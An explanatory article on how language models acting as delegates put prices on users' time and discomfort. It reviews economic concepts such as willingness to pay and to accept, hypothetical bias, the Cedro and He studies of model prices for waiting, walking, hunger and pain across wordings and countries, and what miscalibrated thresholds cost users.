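# Language models as stand-ins for a user's preferences in personal money decisions

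## What it takes to stand in for someone's preferences

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly act for people as well as advise them. They book rooms, buy goods, and accept or turn down offers. A model that acts without asking about each decision is a delegate, and the person whose money and comfort are at stake is its user. Most of these decisions trade money against time, comfort or quality, so a delegate's choices imply an exchange rate between money and each of the others. Economists and computer scientists have begun to measure these rates and compare them with people's own.

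Suppose a user has just arrived for an appointment she has already paid for, and the business offers to refund €5 if she waits an hour. She has no other plans that day, the waiting room has snacks and a bathroom, and her assistant must answer yes or no for her. The assistant can't answer without putting a value on her hour. Saying yes treats the hour as worth €5 or less, and saying no treats it as worth more, unless the assistant had some other reason to refuse, such as distrust of the offer.

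Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) tested six models on almost exactly this case in *Cash or Comfort?*. A single answer gives only an upper or lower limit on the payment a model requires, so they repeated the question with rewards from €0.10 to €1,000 and fitted a logit model, which converts differences in value between options into probabilities of choosing each. A model's price of inconvenience is the payment at which it accepts the offer half the time. For an hour's wait, this ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

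Three terms from economics help describe what such a price should match. A valuation is the amount of money that someone considers equal in worth to a good, a feature or an inconvenience. If €12 and a free hour are worth the same to a person, her valuation of the hour is €12. Willingness to pay is the most she would give up to get something. If she would pay €8 to skip a queue but not €9, her willingness to pay is €8. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, add that at exactly that price she does not care whether she buys. Willingness to accept is the least she would take to put up with something or to give it up, say €12 to stand in that same queue. Whether the €5 refund is enough for her depends on her willingness to accept. If the business had instead asked for a €5 fee to see her an hour sooner, her decision about the same hour would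 have depended on her willingness to pay.

A stated preference is what someone says she wants or would choose when her answer has no consequences. For example, a traveller might tell a survey that she would pay €30 more for a quiet room. A revealed preference is what her actual choices imply she wants. If she then books the noisy room to save €20, quiet was worth less than €20 to her that night.

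Neither kind of preference is certain to match what is good for her. In *Valuing Health Risks*, the economist Hammitt borrows a distinction between preferences that explain a person's observed actions and "normative" preferences that represent her actual interests. He asks his audience whether 5 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 is the larger chance. Someone who doesn't realize it is the second can sincerely choose the wrong insurance policy, and a delegate that copied her choices would copy the mistake. Research on language models mostly sets this problem aside and takes what people say or choose as the target, which is reasonable for decisions about an hour in a waiting room but less so for decisions about a pension.

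### Four standards for a proxy

People who call a delegate reliable can mean several things, and a model can meet one of them while failing another.

Average agreement holds when the model's valuation is close to the mean valuation of a human sample. It is the easiest standard to check, because it requires only a published survey and no information about a particular user. It can also be nearly worthless to the people concerned. Suppose Ana values an hour of her time at €5, Ben values his at €25, and a model acting for both values an hour at €15. The model matches their average exactly. If a business offers €10 for an hour's wait, the model refuses for both, and Ana misses a trade that would have left her €5 better off. If the offer is €20, the model accepts for both, and Ben ends up €5 worse off. The model decides wrongly for Ana on every offer between €5 and €15, and for Ben on every offer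 between €15 and €25. If offers are spread evenly from €0 to €30, it is wrong for each person a third of the time, and each mistake costs that person €5 on average.

Ana and Ben would care about individual agreement, which means that the model chooses what that particular user would have chosen. Researchers can express it as a match rate, the share of a user's choices that the model predicts correctly. A model that got every user's valuation right would also get the mean right, but a model can get the mean right and still be wrong about individual users. To predict Ana's choices better than the mean does, the model has to learn something about her from her past choices, a description of her, or what she tells it.

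Another standard, stability, requires that the model's choice not change with wording, order or other details that should not matter. Without it, the agreement standards are hard to measure. If a model's price for an hour is €12 under one phrasing and €4 under another, its match with a human mean of €12 holds only for the first phrasing. But stability is easy to achieve on its own, since a model that refuses every offer is perfectly stable. Hammitt proposes a two-sided test for human valuations that carries over well to models: they should be insensitive to framing and sensitive to what ought to matter, such as how much of a good is on offer. A delegate should therefore set a higher price for two hours than for one, and the same price for an hour as for sixty minutes.

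The last standard is adherence to the user's instructions. If Ben has told his assistant never to accept a wait of more than half an hour, then accepting an hour for €40 is a failure, even though he values the hour at €25. But following instructions does not guarantee a good choice. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover, perhaps on a non-refundable ticket. The agent did what she asked, but she would have ruled out the layover if she had thought of it. Ellis and Huang attribute the problem to people's inability to spell out everything they want, rather than to the agent having wishes of its own.

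In the flight case, adherence and individual agreement conflict. If an agent quietly bought a more expensive ticket with a short connection, it might have guessed this traveller's preference correctly, but she could no longer rely on it to follow her instructions. The next traveller might also be a student who meant "cheapest" literally. Asking the traveller would resolve the conflict, but it would take time that she delegated the task to save.

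### An imprecise yardstick

Average and individual agreement both require a human valuation to compare against, and some economists doubt that surveys can provide one. An OECD review of the dispute reports the view of Jerry Hausman, a long-standing critic, that survey respondents "invent their answers on the fly". He has three complaints: people say they would pay more than they actually do, their answers barely change with the amount of the good on offer, and their willingness to accept is far higher than their willingness to pay. He is criticizing the survey method that governments use to value things without a market price, such as clean air, but each complaint is also relevant to valuing hotel rooms and waiting times.

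To measure how far people overstate what they would pay, researchers often use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery to find out what they would really pay. A participant names the most she would pay for an item such as a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at or below her figure, she must buy the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise she gets nothing. Her figure affects whether she buys but not the price, so she does best by telling the truth. If the mug is worth €8 to her, she could end up paying €9 for it by naming €10, or miss the chance to buy it for €7 by naming €6. Researchers compare these binding answers with those people give when no money will change hands, and call the gap hypothetical bias.

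Estimates of the size of hypothetical bias vary widely. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies and found that stated willingness to pay exceeded actual willingness to pay by 21% on average, and by more for expensive products and specialty goods. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, covered both public and private goods, with 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, but a few very large ratios (up to 25) raised the mean to 2.60. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an update with 462 observations from 87 studies, reports a factor of two, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 50 papers, reports an average of 3.2.

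Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the mix of goods and in whether analysts report a mean or a median. The lower figures look like the better guide for the small sums in most delegated decisions. In Murphy and colleagues' regression, a stated $10 corresponded to roughly $10 in actual payment, and the ratio of stated to actual payment reached two only at about $32.50.

The form of the question matters too, though the two main analyses seem to conflict on how. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstate willingness to pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct ones. In an indirect method, people choose among products that differ in price and other features, and the analyst infers their willingness to pay from those choices. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice-based methods, but they count a yes-or-no question about a single price as choice-based,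 while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as direct. When a model's choices are compared with the results of a human choice experiment, the human figure may itself be too high.

How far people misstate the payment they would want for an inconvenience, as in the waiting room case, is much less clear than how far they overstate what they would pay for a product. Murphy and colleagues restricted their data to willingness to pay because they found too few studies that compared hypothetical and real willingness to accept. An earlier meta-analysis by List and Gallet had reported more bias for willingness to accept, but that result depended on two extreme values from a single study.

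Hausman's complaint about amounts has some support in Hammitt's own surveys, which asked Americans what they would pay for food with a lower risk of stomach illness. For the same small reduction in risk, the estimated payment was $1.36 when the illness was mild and lasted a day, and $1.67 when it lasted a week, an increase of less than a quarter for an illness seven times as long. Small probabilities are hard to think about, so people's answers probably track duration less well here than they would for an hour on a bench. Still, it would be odd to require a model's prices to rise smoothly with the length of a discomfort without checking whether people's do.

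The disparity between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) has the longest record of the three. In the classic experiment, researchers give some subjects a coffee mug and ask how much they would accept to give it back, then ask subjects without a mug how much they would pay for one. The owners ask for more than the others offer. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies on goods from chocolates to nuclear waste sites and found a mean WTA/WTP ratio of 7.17 and a median of 2.60. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, reviewed 76 studies and used geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high ratios.

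| Type of good | Horowitz and McConnell, mean ratio | Tunçel and Hammitt, geometric mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Public and non-market goods | 10.4 | 6.2 (environmental), 3.9 (other) |
| Health and safety | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Leisure or travel time | not separated | 1.5 |
| All goods | 7.2 | 3.3 |

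In both reviews, the ratio is lower for goods that are more like those sold in shops. Horowitz and McConnell found no significant difference between experiments with real money and hypothetical ones. Tunçel and Hammitt agree that hypothetical questions are not the whole cause of the disparity, though they find it is smaller among people who have experience valuing the good in a market or in repeated trials. For a delegate that makes decisions about waiting time, the relevant ratio is presumably 1.5, which is based on seven experiments in three studies.

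These ratios allow rough conversions. Suppose a survey finds that people would pay €12 on average for some ordinary good. Dividing by 1.21 to correct for overstatement gives about €10 in real payments, and multiplying that by 1.6 gives about €16 as the amount they would want for giving it up. A model's selling price of €16 can therefore be consistent with a survey result of €12. But the highest and lowest of the six models' prices for an hour's wait differ by a factor of about 55, which is far larger than any of the average corrections above.

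Conversions of this sort work for groups at best. In *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues surveyed 3,000 American adults with real money at stake and found that the people who would pay more for a lottery ticket were not the ones who would demand more to part with one. The correlation was slightly negative across the whole sample and about 0.15 to 0.2 in published experiments with students, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Each person's answers on each measure were fairly stable over time, so they were not just noise. Chapman, Dean and colleagues again found the two measures weakly correlated at best in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023), which used four surveys and 4,000 adults.

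Choices about lotteries differ from choices about waiting, and the older experiments that Horowitz and McConnell cite gave somewhat higher correlations, 0.24 and 0.35. But if anything similar holds for time and comfort, individual agreement is much harder to achieve. Watching Ben pay €25 to skip a queue shows a delegate what he will pay, but it may reveal very little about the refund that would make him join one.

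### How well people predict each other

It would be unfair to expect a model to predict preferences perfectly, since people often choose for one another and often get it wrong. In 1987 Hoch asked people to predict others' attitudes, interests and purchases. Their predictions for the average American consumer had a correlation of 0.08 with the real answers, which is close to useless. Their predictions for their own spouses had a correlation of 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the spouses' answers. In 1997 Swann and Gill had people predict how much another person would like activities such as cleaning a room, going to a bar or playing a board game, and found correlations of 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for college roommates. For new product concepts, where a spouse has no habits to go on, Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale found a correlation of only 0.27 in 1986.

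Being together longer does not reliably make people better at predicting their partner's preferences. In *Older but not wiser* (2011), Benjamin Scheibehenne, Jutta Mata and Peter Todd asked younger and older couples to predict each other's preferences in three domains. The predictions generally beat chance, but the longer a couple had been together, the less accurate they were and the more they overrated their accuracy. According to Science News' *Getting to not know you*, the study included 38 young couples and 20 older ones, and the gap between them was widest on food, where one would expect long-married people to know each other's preferences. Gawker's *Love Means Not Knowing Anything About Your Partner* puts accuracy at 47% for the young couples and 40% for the older ones, though Gawker is a gossip site and therefore a weak source for these figures.

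Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, found that knowing someone well can make predictions of their preferences less accurate when the predictor receives feedback about that person's attitudes to the products. They attribute this to what people retrieve from memory about the other person, rather than to a lack of information or a habit of projecting their own tastes. A language model with a long record of its user could plausibly make a similar mistake.

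*Preference Prediction in Couples* reviews earlier research suggesting that other people's likes are easier to predict than their dislikes, because likes are less ambiguous. This is a problem for a delegate whose main job is to know what its user would refuse to tolerate. Hammitt notes that outsiders make a related error, since people who live with an impairment often report that it is less bad than others imagine.

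*An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy* distinguishes general accuracy, such as knowing that a partner dislikes romantic comedies, from specific accuracy, such as knowing that he likes *When Harry Met Sally* anyway. A delegate could likewise know that Ben hates waiting but not that he would happily spend an hour in a bookshop café.

These figures set a low standard, but they can't be compared directly with a model's match rate. They concern tastes and habits rather than sums of money, and most are correlations between ratings. A match rate is the percentage of choices predicted correctly, and random guessing between two options would average 50%. In 2026, Ellis and Huang reported that Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of people's choices between lotteries after seeing 13 of their earlier choices, and 71% from their written instructions. The natural comparison would have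 been a spouse or friend with the same information.

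## Experiments that make models price waiting, walking, hunger and pain

Cedro and colleagues made models price four discomforts: an hour in a waiting room, a longer walk, a late meal and an electric shock. The study appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in September 2026. The preprint covers six models from 2024 and early 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google), Llama 3.3 70B (Meta), DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek), GPT-4o (OpenAI), Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic). All six have newer successors, so the exact prices matter less today than the kinds of error that produced them. A 2026 follow-up put the waiting question to more recent models.

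### From yes or no to a price

Every prompt tells the model that it is an assistant, must decide for the user, and may answer only yes or no. The hunger scenario offers the user money to wait longer for a food delivery. In the pain scenario, the user is in a social science experiment that pays participants to receive electric shocks, which are painful but not dangerous. The shocks range in strength from 0, which the user can't feel, to 100, the limit the user has said they would not want to exceed.

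In the first stage, Cedro and colleagues varied both the reward and the size of the discomfort, and mapped how often each model accepted each combination. They asked each question five times because they ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, a setting at which the same question can get different answers. For most models and scenarios, a sharp boundary on the map separated refusals from acceptances.

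In the second stage, they fixed the discomfort at 60 minutes, 5 kilometres or half the user's pain tolerance and offered a hundred rewards from €0.10 to €1,000, spaced on a logarithmic scale so that each is roughly 10% higher than the last. With five repeats, that makes 500 answers for every price. The logit model that they fitted to the answers is a logistic curve:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

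Here x measures the reward, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The price of inconvenience is the value of x where a + bx = 0, because the probability of a yes is then one half. The definition comes from experiments by Keeling and colleagues in 2024 on whether models trade other goals against pain and pleasure.

The price gives the middle of the curve but not its steepness, b, which also matters to a user. Two models could both have a price of €5, while one refuses every €4 offer and the other accepts four in ten. The method also assumes that a higher reward always makes a yes more likely, which was not true for some of the models.

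### Six price lists

| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

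Prices for walking vary the least of the four, with the highest about 14 times the lowest. For an extra hour without food, Mixtral tended to accept any reward, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet required more than €50. For the shock, Llama accepted about €1 and Mixtral refused even €1,000.

The models rank the discomforts differently and also disagree about how much comfort is worth overall, so a user can't find one that suits her just by choosing between low and high prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for the late meal is eleven times its price for the shock, whereas GPT-4o's price for the shock is six times its price for the late meal. A single correction, such as doubling every price, would not make the two models agree.

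Some of the patterns make sense. A 5-kilometre walk takes about an hour at a normal pace, and Cedro and colleagues say that five of the six models, all but GPT-4o, price it on a similar scale to an hour's wait. That description fits Gemini poorly, since its price for the walk is 13 times its price for the wait. Every model except Mixtral requires more money for an hour's delay to a meal than for an hour's delay to an appointment, as most hungry people presumably would.

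### Free money, round sums and a euro for ten hours

The first stage tested many combinations, which revealed behaviour that can't be seen from a single price. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, and the most extreme case in the study was the acceptance of a ten-hour wait for €1. Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly two thirds of the user's tolerance. Mixtral, by contrast, turned down €1,000 for a 10-kilometre walk and for a shock at a tenth of the user's tolerance.

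Llama accepted about €0.96 for a one-hour wait and about €1 for a five-hour wait, so it fails the sensitivity half of Hammitt's two-sided test. It may have switched to yes as soon as the offer contained a whole euro, because the prompts give each reward as a number of euros and a number of cents. If the hundred rewards are evenly spaced, they jump from about €0.93 to about €1.02. This is a guess, and it can't fully account for the results, because Llama's prices for walking and hunger are higher.

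Each of the six models also tended, in at least one scenario, to reject or undervalue money that came with no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that the offer was suspicious. Cedro and colleagues cite psychological research in which people also turned down free money because they inferred a hidden drawback. A cautious delegate might be right to decline, since a real message promising €1,000 for nothing is more likely to be a fraud than a gift. But the refusals stopped abruptly once the offer involved some inconvenience, even though €1,000 for a short wait is almost as suspicious.

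Some models rejected rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting the amounts on either side, which is harder to justify. The effect was clearest for DeepSeek in the waiting scenario and for Llama in the hunger scenario. It matters because businesses usually make offers in round numbers. The fitted prices probably don't reflect this pattern, since a hundred evenly spaced steps from €0.10 to €1,000 would skip €1, €10 and €100.

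### The same hour in other words

The fits are fairly precise. When Cedro and colleagues refitted the curves on 2,000 random resamples of the answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for the hour's wait had a standard deviation of only €0.70. But that figure covers only chance variation in the answers to one wording, and changing the wording affected the price far more. The researchers tried ten small changes to the waiting prompt, each of which an assistant could plausibly meet in everyday use. This table gives the price of the hour under five of them.

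| Wording | Gemini | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-4o | Mixtral | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (English, third person) | €0.20 | €0.96 | €1.82 | €5.32 | €7.95 | €11.09 |
| First person | €1.19 | €0.92 | €4.41 | €2.49 | €2.93 | €6.74 |
| Reasoning before the answer | under €0.10 | €0.92 | €1.51 | €3.23 | €0.55 | €10.50 |
| French | €0.37 | €6.14 | €3.95 | €7.40 | €90.32 | €16.34 |
| Dutch | €0.52 | €1.72 | €2.59 | €10.88 | over €1,000 | €29.99 |
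| Chinese | €0.70 | over €1,000 | €4.26 | €4.76 | over €1,000 | €5.94 |

Language had the largest effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would accept a €20 refund for the hour on behalf of a Belgian who writes in English, but would refuse it if she switched to Dutch. Llama's price barely moved when other details changed in the English prompts, but in Chinese it refused everything below €1,000. Cedro and colleagues considered whether the models were using the language to infer where the user lives and what things cost there. They found that the pattern doesn't support this explanation, since French, Dutch and Chinese prompts often produced much higher prices without a correspondingly higher cost of living.

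The first-person version also opens with a greeting and asks for help with a decision, so the model's role is closer to an adviser's than a delegate's. Gemini's price rose sixfold and Claude's fell by about 40%, so the highest price was 7 times the lowest instead of 55 times. The design can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the pronoun, but the results suggest that people who are happy with an assistant's advice about an offer shouldn't assume it would decide the same way on its own.

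Some shifts are reasonable, since a delayed doctor's appointment may well matter more to a user than a delayed haircut, and a good delegate would take that into account. Most models raised their price when the appointment was with a general practitioner, and Mixtral's went from €7.95 to €31.98. But Claude's fell to €7.95, and GPT-4o put a higher price on waiting for a hairdresser (€6.88) than for a doctor (€5.82). Llama gave €0.96 for every appointment.

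Stating the user's gender changed every model's price except Llama's. For most models, mentioning a gender had more effect than which gender it was. Claude's price, for example, dropped from €11.09 to €8.87 for a woman and €8.57 for a man. But Gemini and Mixtral priced a woman's hour lower than a man's, at €0.30 against €0.76 for Gemini and €5.41 against €8.29 for Mixtral.

While debugging, the researchers found an offer that Gemini accepted or rejected depending on a single space in the prompt, even at a temperature of 0, where chance should play almost no part. They present this as a curiosity and did not measure how often it happens.

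Asking models to reason before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) removed or reduced some of the odd answers. DeepSeek and GPT-4o stopped refusing free money, and Llama, Mixtral and Claude refused it much less often. DeepSeek and Mixtral largely stopped rejecting round sums. These cases need only a moment's thought, because getting €1,000 without waiting is better than getting nothing without waiting, if the offer is genuine.

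A model can't work out the value of an hour by reasoning, and reasoning did not help here. It lowered the price that all six models put on an hour. Gemini's price, already the lowest, dropped below 10 cents, and Mixtral's fell to a fourteenth of what it had been. The boundary between yes and no also became noisier for every model. Reasoning may have made the models treat the offer as a calculation in which the money is a definite gain and an hour with nothing planned is a small loss, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

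### Whether the low prices are too low

The preprint describes some of the prices as "unreasonably low" and calls models that take small sums for large discomforts greedy. These are the researchers' own judgements, as they did not put the questions to any people. We therefore can't tell from the study what people would have charged for the hour, how many would have turned down the free €1,000, or whether €4.77 or €148.74 is closer to what a typical person would want for the shock.

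Models' prices for time, at least, can be checked against human data. Transport economists have long estimated what people would pay to save an hour of travel. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) puts these estimates at about 25% of the after-tax wage or 30% of the gross wage in the European literature, and about 50% of the after-tax wage in low- and middle-income countries. It also cites a 2026 study by Yan, Liu and Yin that found strong agreement between models and people on the value of travel time.

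By the European rule, a person who takes home €20 an hour would pay about €5 to save an hour. At Tunçel and Hammitt's ratio of 1.5 for leisure and travel time, she would want about €7.50 to give up an hour. The values from GPT-4o, Mixtral and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, €5.32 to €11.09, are of similar size. Gemini's €0.20 would fit someone who takes home less than €1 an hour, and Llama's €0.96 someone who takes home less than €4.

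Sitting in a waiting room with snacks on an otherwise empty day may be more pleasant than sitting in traffic, which would justify a lower price, but probably not one 25 or more times lower. No version of the rule supports a price of €1 for ten hours. The criticism that the prices are unreasonably low is therefore well supported for the models that set the lowest prices in the waiting scenario, but it remains an opinion for hunger and pain, where no comparable rule exists.

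### What a wrong threshold costs

A price that is off by a few euros may or may not matter, depending on the offers that come in and on the user. Suppose that refunds for an hour's wait are spread evenly between €0 and €20, and that a model accepts everything above its threshold t and refuses everything below it. If the user's hour is really worth v, the mistakes fall between t and v, as they did for Ana and Ben. Such an offer turns up with probability |v − t| / 20, and the average mistake costs |v − t| / 2. The average loss per offer is therefore

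(v − t)² / 40

Because the gap is squared, a threshold twice as far off costs four times as much. The next table applies the formula to Ana, whose hour is worth €5, and Clara, whose hour is worth €15. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Delegate | Ana's average loss per offer | Clara's average loss per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (€0.96) | €0.41 | €4.93 |
| GPT-4o (€5.32) | under €0.01 | €2.34 |
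| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (€11.09) | €0.93 | €0.38 |
| Accepts everything | €0.63 | €5.63 |
| Refuses everything | €5.63 | €0.63 |

GPT-4o is almost perfect for Ana, while Claude is the best of the three for Clara. Llama is a better delegate than Claude for Ana but a far worse one for Clara. Choosing between the models therefore requires knowing something about the user. The dividing line between GPT-4o and Claude is about €8.20, halfway between their thresholds.

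The bottom row also shows whether Clara should delegate at all, because ignoring every offer has the same result as refusing it. Without a delegate, she loses €0.63 per offer in missed opportunities. Compared with that, Claude leaves her €0.24 per offer better off, GPT-4o leaves her €1.72 worse off, and Llama leaves her €4.30 worse off because it keeps selling her hour for less than it is worth to her. Ana is better off with any of the three than with no delegate, because most offers in this range are good for her.

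The wording of a request can change these figures as much as the choice of model does. If GPT-4o receives Clara's request in the first person, its threshold drops to €2.49 and her average loss rises from €2.34 to €3.91. If Ana writes to Claude in Dutch, its threshold is €29.99, which is higher than any offer she will get, so it refuses them all and her loss rises from €0.93 to €5.63.

The example understates the models' mistakes in one respect, because it treats their thresholds as sharp. A model that answers inconsistently near its threshold makes additional mistakes on offers it would otherwise get right. Real offers are also unlikely to be spread so evenly. A business that knew it was dealing with Llama could offer Clara €1 every time, and she would lose €14 on each offer.

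### Newer models and 193 countries

He and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the first study, repeated the waiting question in 2026, adding only a line giving the country the user was in. They used all 193 United Nations member states and tested five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Haiku and Mini are their makers' small, cheap models, so the results may not carry over to the flagship models.

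The offers ran from $1 to $25 in 50-cent steps. The researchers asked every question five times at a temperature of 0, in three wordings, and collected about 140,000 answers per model. They recorded any price below $1 as $1 and any price above $25 as $25. The table gives the average price in dollars for an hour's wait. The figure after ± is a standard deviation, which mostly reflects variation between wordings.

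| Continent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 Mini | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13.1 ± 10.0 | 2.3 ± 0.8 | 1.1 ± 0.0 | 4.6 ± 4.1 | 16.5 ± 7.5 |
| Asia | 16.1 ± 8.3 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 2.7 ± 0.1 | 5.5 ± 5.5 | 16.2 ± 7.7 |
| Europe | 20.7 ± 6.8 | 6.6 ± 1.2 | 6.3 ± 0.8 | 8.8 ± 9.0 | 18.5 ± 6.0 |
| North America | 15.3 ± 9.0 | 3.8 ± 0.9 | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 6.5 ± 6.4 | 17.5 ± 6.6 |
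| Oceania | 15.1 ± 9.0 | 4.3 ± 1.1 | 2.6 ± 0.4 | 5.6 ± 5.5 | 18.2 ± 6.2 |
| South America | 16.8 ± 8.2 | 3.0 ± 0.8 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 6.5 ± 6.0 | 15.4 ± 8.4 |

The very low prices of the first study seem to have disappeared for European users. No model averaged less than $6.30, and the highest average was about three times the lowest. The gap is narrower partly because the $25 ceiling limits the highest prices. The researchers chose $25 as a compromise after a trial with offers of $20, $30 and $40 in ten countries. In a further trial, Claude Haiku 4.5's price for a user in Switzerland was above $25 however they spaced the offers, so its European average would presumably have been higher without the ceiling. GLM-5.2's average for Africa is almost exactly the $1 minimum, so its real price for many African countries may be below $1.

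Stability improved for some models and not for others. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave similar prices under all three wordings. Mistral Large 3's continental averages were between $9 and $18 under the first two wordings, but it priced the hour at $25 for every country under the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 also switched to $25 for most countries under the third wording. GPT-5.4 Mini's prices were nearly the same worldwide under the first wording but varied between continents under the other two.

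The third wording contains the same facts as the first. The most visible differences are that it names the hour's wait before the sum of money and drops the word "reward". He and colleagues did not test which change was responsible, though other researchers have formally examined the effects of order. A developer who rephrased the instructions this way would have turned a delegate that accepts some offers under $25 into one that accepts almost none, probably without noticing.

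Even the choice of which offers to include affected some of the prices. In a trial with six different spacings between offers, DeepSeek V4 Pro's price for a user in Switzerland stayed between $8.50 and $10.00, while Mistral Large 3's price for a user in Afghanistan ranged from $12.30 to over $25. Each question is separate, so the spacing shouldn't affect the price if a model has a clear boundary between yes and no. Mistral's result suggests that it had no clear boundary, and that its single price reflects the curve-fitting more than how the model decides.

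The follow-up did not include offers of free money, waits of different lengths, or any discomfort other than waiting, so it can't show whether newer models still make the other mistakes seen in 2025.

### A price that depends on the user's country

All five models valued an hour most highly in Europe. Four valued it least in Africa, and Mistral Large 3 valued it least in South America. To see what might explain the differences, He and colleagues compared each model's prices with three national figures: average income, economic output per person adjusted for local prices, and a patience score from surveys that ask people to choose between money now and more money later. For each figure, they calculated R², the share of the variation between countries that the figure accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

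Average income explained 84% of the variation in GLM-5.2's prices, 82% in DeepSeek V4 Pro's, 39% in GPT-5.4 Mini's, 26% in Claude Haiku 4.5's and 24% in Mistral Large 3's. Economic output explained less for every model, but the comparison is uneven because the income figures covered only 113 countries and the output figures covered 179. When the researchers used the same 83 countries throughout, income explained more than output only for DeepSeek and GLM. On the full sets of countries, the patience score explained less than 30% of the variation for every model.

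He and colleagues also report that the models undervalue time in Asia and South America, meaning that most countries there fall below the line that best relates a model's own prices to economic output. On average, only 28% of Asian countries and 24% of South American ones were above the line, compared with 65% in Oceania and a little over half in Africa and Europe. These percentages describe how a model treats one region relative to others of similar wealth. They don't show that the price is below what people in Brazil or Vietnam would ask, because a model whose prices were far too high everywhere would still put some countries below the line. They also don't measure how far below the line a country falls.

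The wage rules provide a rough check on these prices. In Europe, a price of $6.60 corresponds to a take-home wage of about $26 an hour, and Claude Haiku 4.5's $20.70 corresponds to about $83 an hour. In low- and middle-income countries, where an hour is worth about half the after-tax wage, GLM-5.2's African average of $1.10 corresponds to a wage of $2.20, and Claude Haiku 4.5's $13.10 corresponds to $26. These wages would be somewhat lower for an hour given up, because the rules are for payments to save time. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 seem to refuse many offers that most users would gladly take, most often for people in poor countries.

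In their paper, He and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a delegate should use the user's country at all. Wages, living costs and the actual cost of a delay differ between countries, so some variation is reasonable. But people may see it as unfair for a machine to assign different values to human time, and the researchers find no consensus on what fairness would require.

Using the same price for every user is not obviously fair, though. The price of an hour is an exchange rate between time and money, and it is lower for a poor person because a dollar does more for her, not because her time matters less. Suppose an hour is worth $1 to a user in Nairobi, and she receives offers spread evenly from $0 to $20. A delegate using Claude Haiku 4.5's African average of $13.10 would cost her an average of $3.66 per offer, nearly all of it from turning down refunds she would have wanted. With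 GLM-5.2's $1.10, she would lose almost nothing.

GLM-5.2 would set the same price for a surgeon in the same city whose hour is worth $15. She would lose $4.83 per offer, because her assistant would keep selling her time at a rate that suits her country's average income. She has the stronger complaint about unfair treatment, since the model has judged her by her location alone. The same would happen to a European engineer on a work trip there, because the prompt gives only the user's location. For these users, country is a poor substitute for personal information such as their income or a minimum price they have set themselves.

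## Hotel, travel and product choices compared with human willingness to pay

The waiting-room experiments price one discomfort at a time. Most purchases combine several features, and a model booking a hotel room for a user has to weigh the view, the floor, the cancellation policy and the price against each other. Economists use choice experiments to estimate a separate price for each feature. They developed the method for people, so researchers can run it on a model and compare the results with published human figures.

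### How choices reveal prices that nobody stated

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in price and several other features. Suppose one room costs HK$2,400 and includes access to the hotel's club, while another costs HK$2,000, lacks the club and is otherwise identical. A guest who takes the first room values the club at HK$400 or more. Most pairs are messier than this, because the room with the club may also be the one without a harbour view. A logit model deals with that by giving every room a score:

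score = b_view × view + b_club × club + … + b_price × price

The logistic curve from the waiting-room study then turns the difference between two rooms' scores into the chance that the guest picks the first. The fitting procedure finds the coefficients (the b's) that best explain all the choices. The price coefficient should be negative, since a higher price makes a room less attractive. Willingness to pay for the club is the price increase that would cancel what the club adds to the score. It equals b_club divided by the size of b_price. Someone whose coefficients are all twice as large chooses more predictably but has the same willingness to pay, because the doubling cancels in the ratio.

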